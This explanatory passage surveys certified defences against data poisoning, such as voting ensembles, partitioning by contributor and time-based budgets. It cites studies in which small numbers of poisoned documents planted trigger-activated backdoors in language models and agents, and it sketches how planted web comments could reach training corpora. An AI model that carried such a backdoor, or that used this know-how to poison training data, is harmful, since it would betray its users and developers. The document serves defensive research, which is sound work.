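In October 2026, Rose and Oprea published a framework for attackers who face several limits at once. The defender sets how many training examples the attacker can change, how far each example's features can move, whether labels can change, and how far the input can move at prediction time. As in BagFlip, the models train on random subsamples with added noise.

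The certificate uses f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. A subsample contains a random number of poisoned examples. For each possible number, Rose and Oprea bound the divergence between the noisy clean and noisy poisoned versions of the subsample. They then average these bounds, weighted by how likely each number is. With a smaller average, the winning class needs a smaller lead.

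RAB, an older defence, adds noise to the entire training set. It was compared with the framework on classifying images of 1s and 7s, where the attacker could move each poisoned image, and the input, by a distance of up to 1. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial beyond 0.5% poisoned data, while the framework's was still over 45% at 2%. RAB does worse because each of its models trains on every poisoned image, whereas each of the framework's models trains on a small subsample that leaves most of them out. Even so, 45% is a weak guarantee, because a program that always answered "1" would be right about half the time, though such a program would be useless when nobody attacks.

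The framework doesn't cover insertions or deletions, so its radii don't apply to a spammer who adds emails to the training data. Random label noise improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes. With more classes, the noise harmed the models more than it weakened the attack.

| Certificate | What the attacker can do | What is guaranteed | Models to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | insert, delete or alter examples | individual predictions | one per partition |
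| Differential privacy, 2019 version | insert, delete or alter examples | expected accuracy | many, each on all the data |
| Smoothing by Rosenfeld and colleagues | flip labels | individual predictions | linear models only |
| Sosnin and colleagues | delete, replace or slightly alter examples | individual predictions | one |
| Rose and Oprea | alter examples and the input within set distances | individual predictions, with 99.9% confidence | 1,000 to 10,000 on small subsamples |

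### What 250 poisoned documents would demand

Souly and colleagues tested a real attack that these radii can be compared with. They pretrained 72 language models and found that, at every model size tested, 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones an attack needed.

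To certify a vote against 250 insertions, the defender must assume that each one changes a vote. The winner then needs a lead of 500 votes, or 501 over a rival that wins ties. Even if all the models agree, the defender needs 501 of them to be sure of certifying every answer. If the winner typically leads by half of the votes, the defender needs about 1,000 models. With random subsamples, each model could train on at most about 1/360 of the data. For generated text, the lead has to be this large at every token.

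Training many models is feasible for fine-tuning because they can all start from the same pretrained network. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 models on 100 examples each for their tool-calling assistant. The main extra computation is running all the models for every answer.

Pretraining is different, because each model has to learn the language from its own share of the text. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that text 501 ways leaves about 519 million tokens per model. At their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters. The defender would need 130 trillion tokens to train 501 models of the original size at the same ratio.

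A certificate for fine-tuning doesn't cover poison in the shared pretrained network. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether backdoors survive the post-training that turns a pretrained network into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using agents that run commands on a computer. They planted 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens of pretraining data, then put a 4-billion-parameter model through full post-training on clean data. On 1.4% of prompts with the trigger, the agent still issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. It never did so without the trigger. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run. With 200 times as much poison, the rate averaged 10.5% over three runs. If a defender fine-tuned 501 copies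 of such a network, all of them could carry the same backdoor and might vote unanimously for the attacker's output.

### How many examples it takes to win one vote

The figure of 501 models comes from assuming that one document can control a model. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, even 100 documents were not enough to plant the backdoor. If a defender could prove that changing a model's vote always takes more than 100 documents, then 250 documents could change at most two votes, and five unanimous models would be enough. But the experiments tested only certain kinds of poisoned document, so they don't prove that every attack needs that many.

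Attacks on fine-tuning can need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a backdoor in an agent with 4 billion parameters, counting an attempt as a success only if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. A black-box certificate against 1,000 insertions needs over 2,000 models. The largest clean dataset in these tests had 3,181 examples, so each model would get about two, which is too few for a useful certificate. A vote among far fewer models might still stop the attack.

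Whether poisoning works depends on more than the number of poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model answer in German when the user's name was Michael. In training sets of 30,000 examples, the backdoor worked best, 58.7% of the time, when 30% of the examples were poisoned and the rest were clean. It never worked when all were poisoned. So a defender who trains a model only on some suspicious examples and sees no effect can't conclude that changing a model's vote would take many more of them. Black-box certificates avoid this problem because they assume that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote.

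### When one contributor supplies thousands of examples

A radius of 250 seems large if each poisoned example comes from a different person. But a single user of a mail program could report 5,000 emails as spam in a week, more than the radius of almost any ensemble.

The defender can instead partition the data by contributor. For example, a mail company could hash each user's account number, so that all of a user's emails go to the same partition. DPA's proof still holds, but the radius is now a number of dishonest users, however many emails each one sends. The partitions may become less even in size, since some users contribute far more than others.

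*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) applies this idea to federated learning, where clients such as phones train a shared model without uploading their data. A malicious client can falsify both its data and the updates it sends. The method draws random groups of clients, trains a separate model with each group, and takes a vote among the models.

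Suppose there are 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and each group has 10 clients. About 18.4% of the possible groups contain at least one malicious client. As with random bagging, the prediction is safe if the winner leads by more than twice that share, which is about 36.8% of the votes. *FLCert* (2022) also certifies a vote among models trained by groups of clients. If the groups do not overlap, one malicious client can change only one vote, as in DPA.

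These certificates are only as reliable as the check on contributors' identities, since a person with 50 accounts counts as 50 contributors. Partitioning the open web by website has a similar weakness, because many sites let strangers post comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a planted comment has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training corpus. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages, which is possible with automated tools. The documents could come from 250 different websites, in which case grouping by site would not reduce the number of partitions they reach.

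### Budgets measured in time

In a second paper from 2023, *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi proposed time as another unit. They measure how long before a prediction the attack began and how long it lasted, so the number of poisoned examples can be unlimited.

Suppose a company trains one model on each week's emails and lets the last 52 models vote. An attack that lasts 21 days can span four calendar weeks, so it can change at most four votes. Each changed vote can reduce the lead by two, so a lead of more than eight votes is safe no matter how many emails the attacker sends in that time. The company has to record the arrival times itself, because an attacker could forge the date in an email. Older models may also be worse at recognising current spam.

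In both settings, the guarantee compares fixed datasets. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider an attacker who watches a model as it learns and adapts the poison to its behaviour. The attacker's budget is the probability that any incoming example is poisoned. The researchers bound the model's average loss in the long run, and so far they can compute the bound for estimating an average and for linear classifiers with two classes.

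DPA's theorem also covers an attacker who adapts, as long as the final dataset is within the radius of the clean one. But if a constant fraction of incoming examples is poisoned, the number of poisoned examples grows with the dataset. At 0.1%, a million examples contain about 1,000 poisoned ones. Honest users may also respond to a poisoned model by sending different data, and those differences count toward the radius too.

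### Use outside research

The evidence in these studies comes from research datasets and models trained for the experiments. None of the studies describes a certified ensemble in a product with real users, although a company could use such a defence without publishing it.

DPA may be easiest to adopt for companies that already use SISA, a 2021 method for removing a person's data from a trained system on request. As Sosnin and colleagues describe it, SISA trains separate models on disjoint parts of the data, so a deletion requires retraining only the affected model. A company that runs such a system already has most of what DPA requires. If it assigns the data by a fixed hash and makes the training repeatable, it can compute a certified radius from the votes it already collects.
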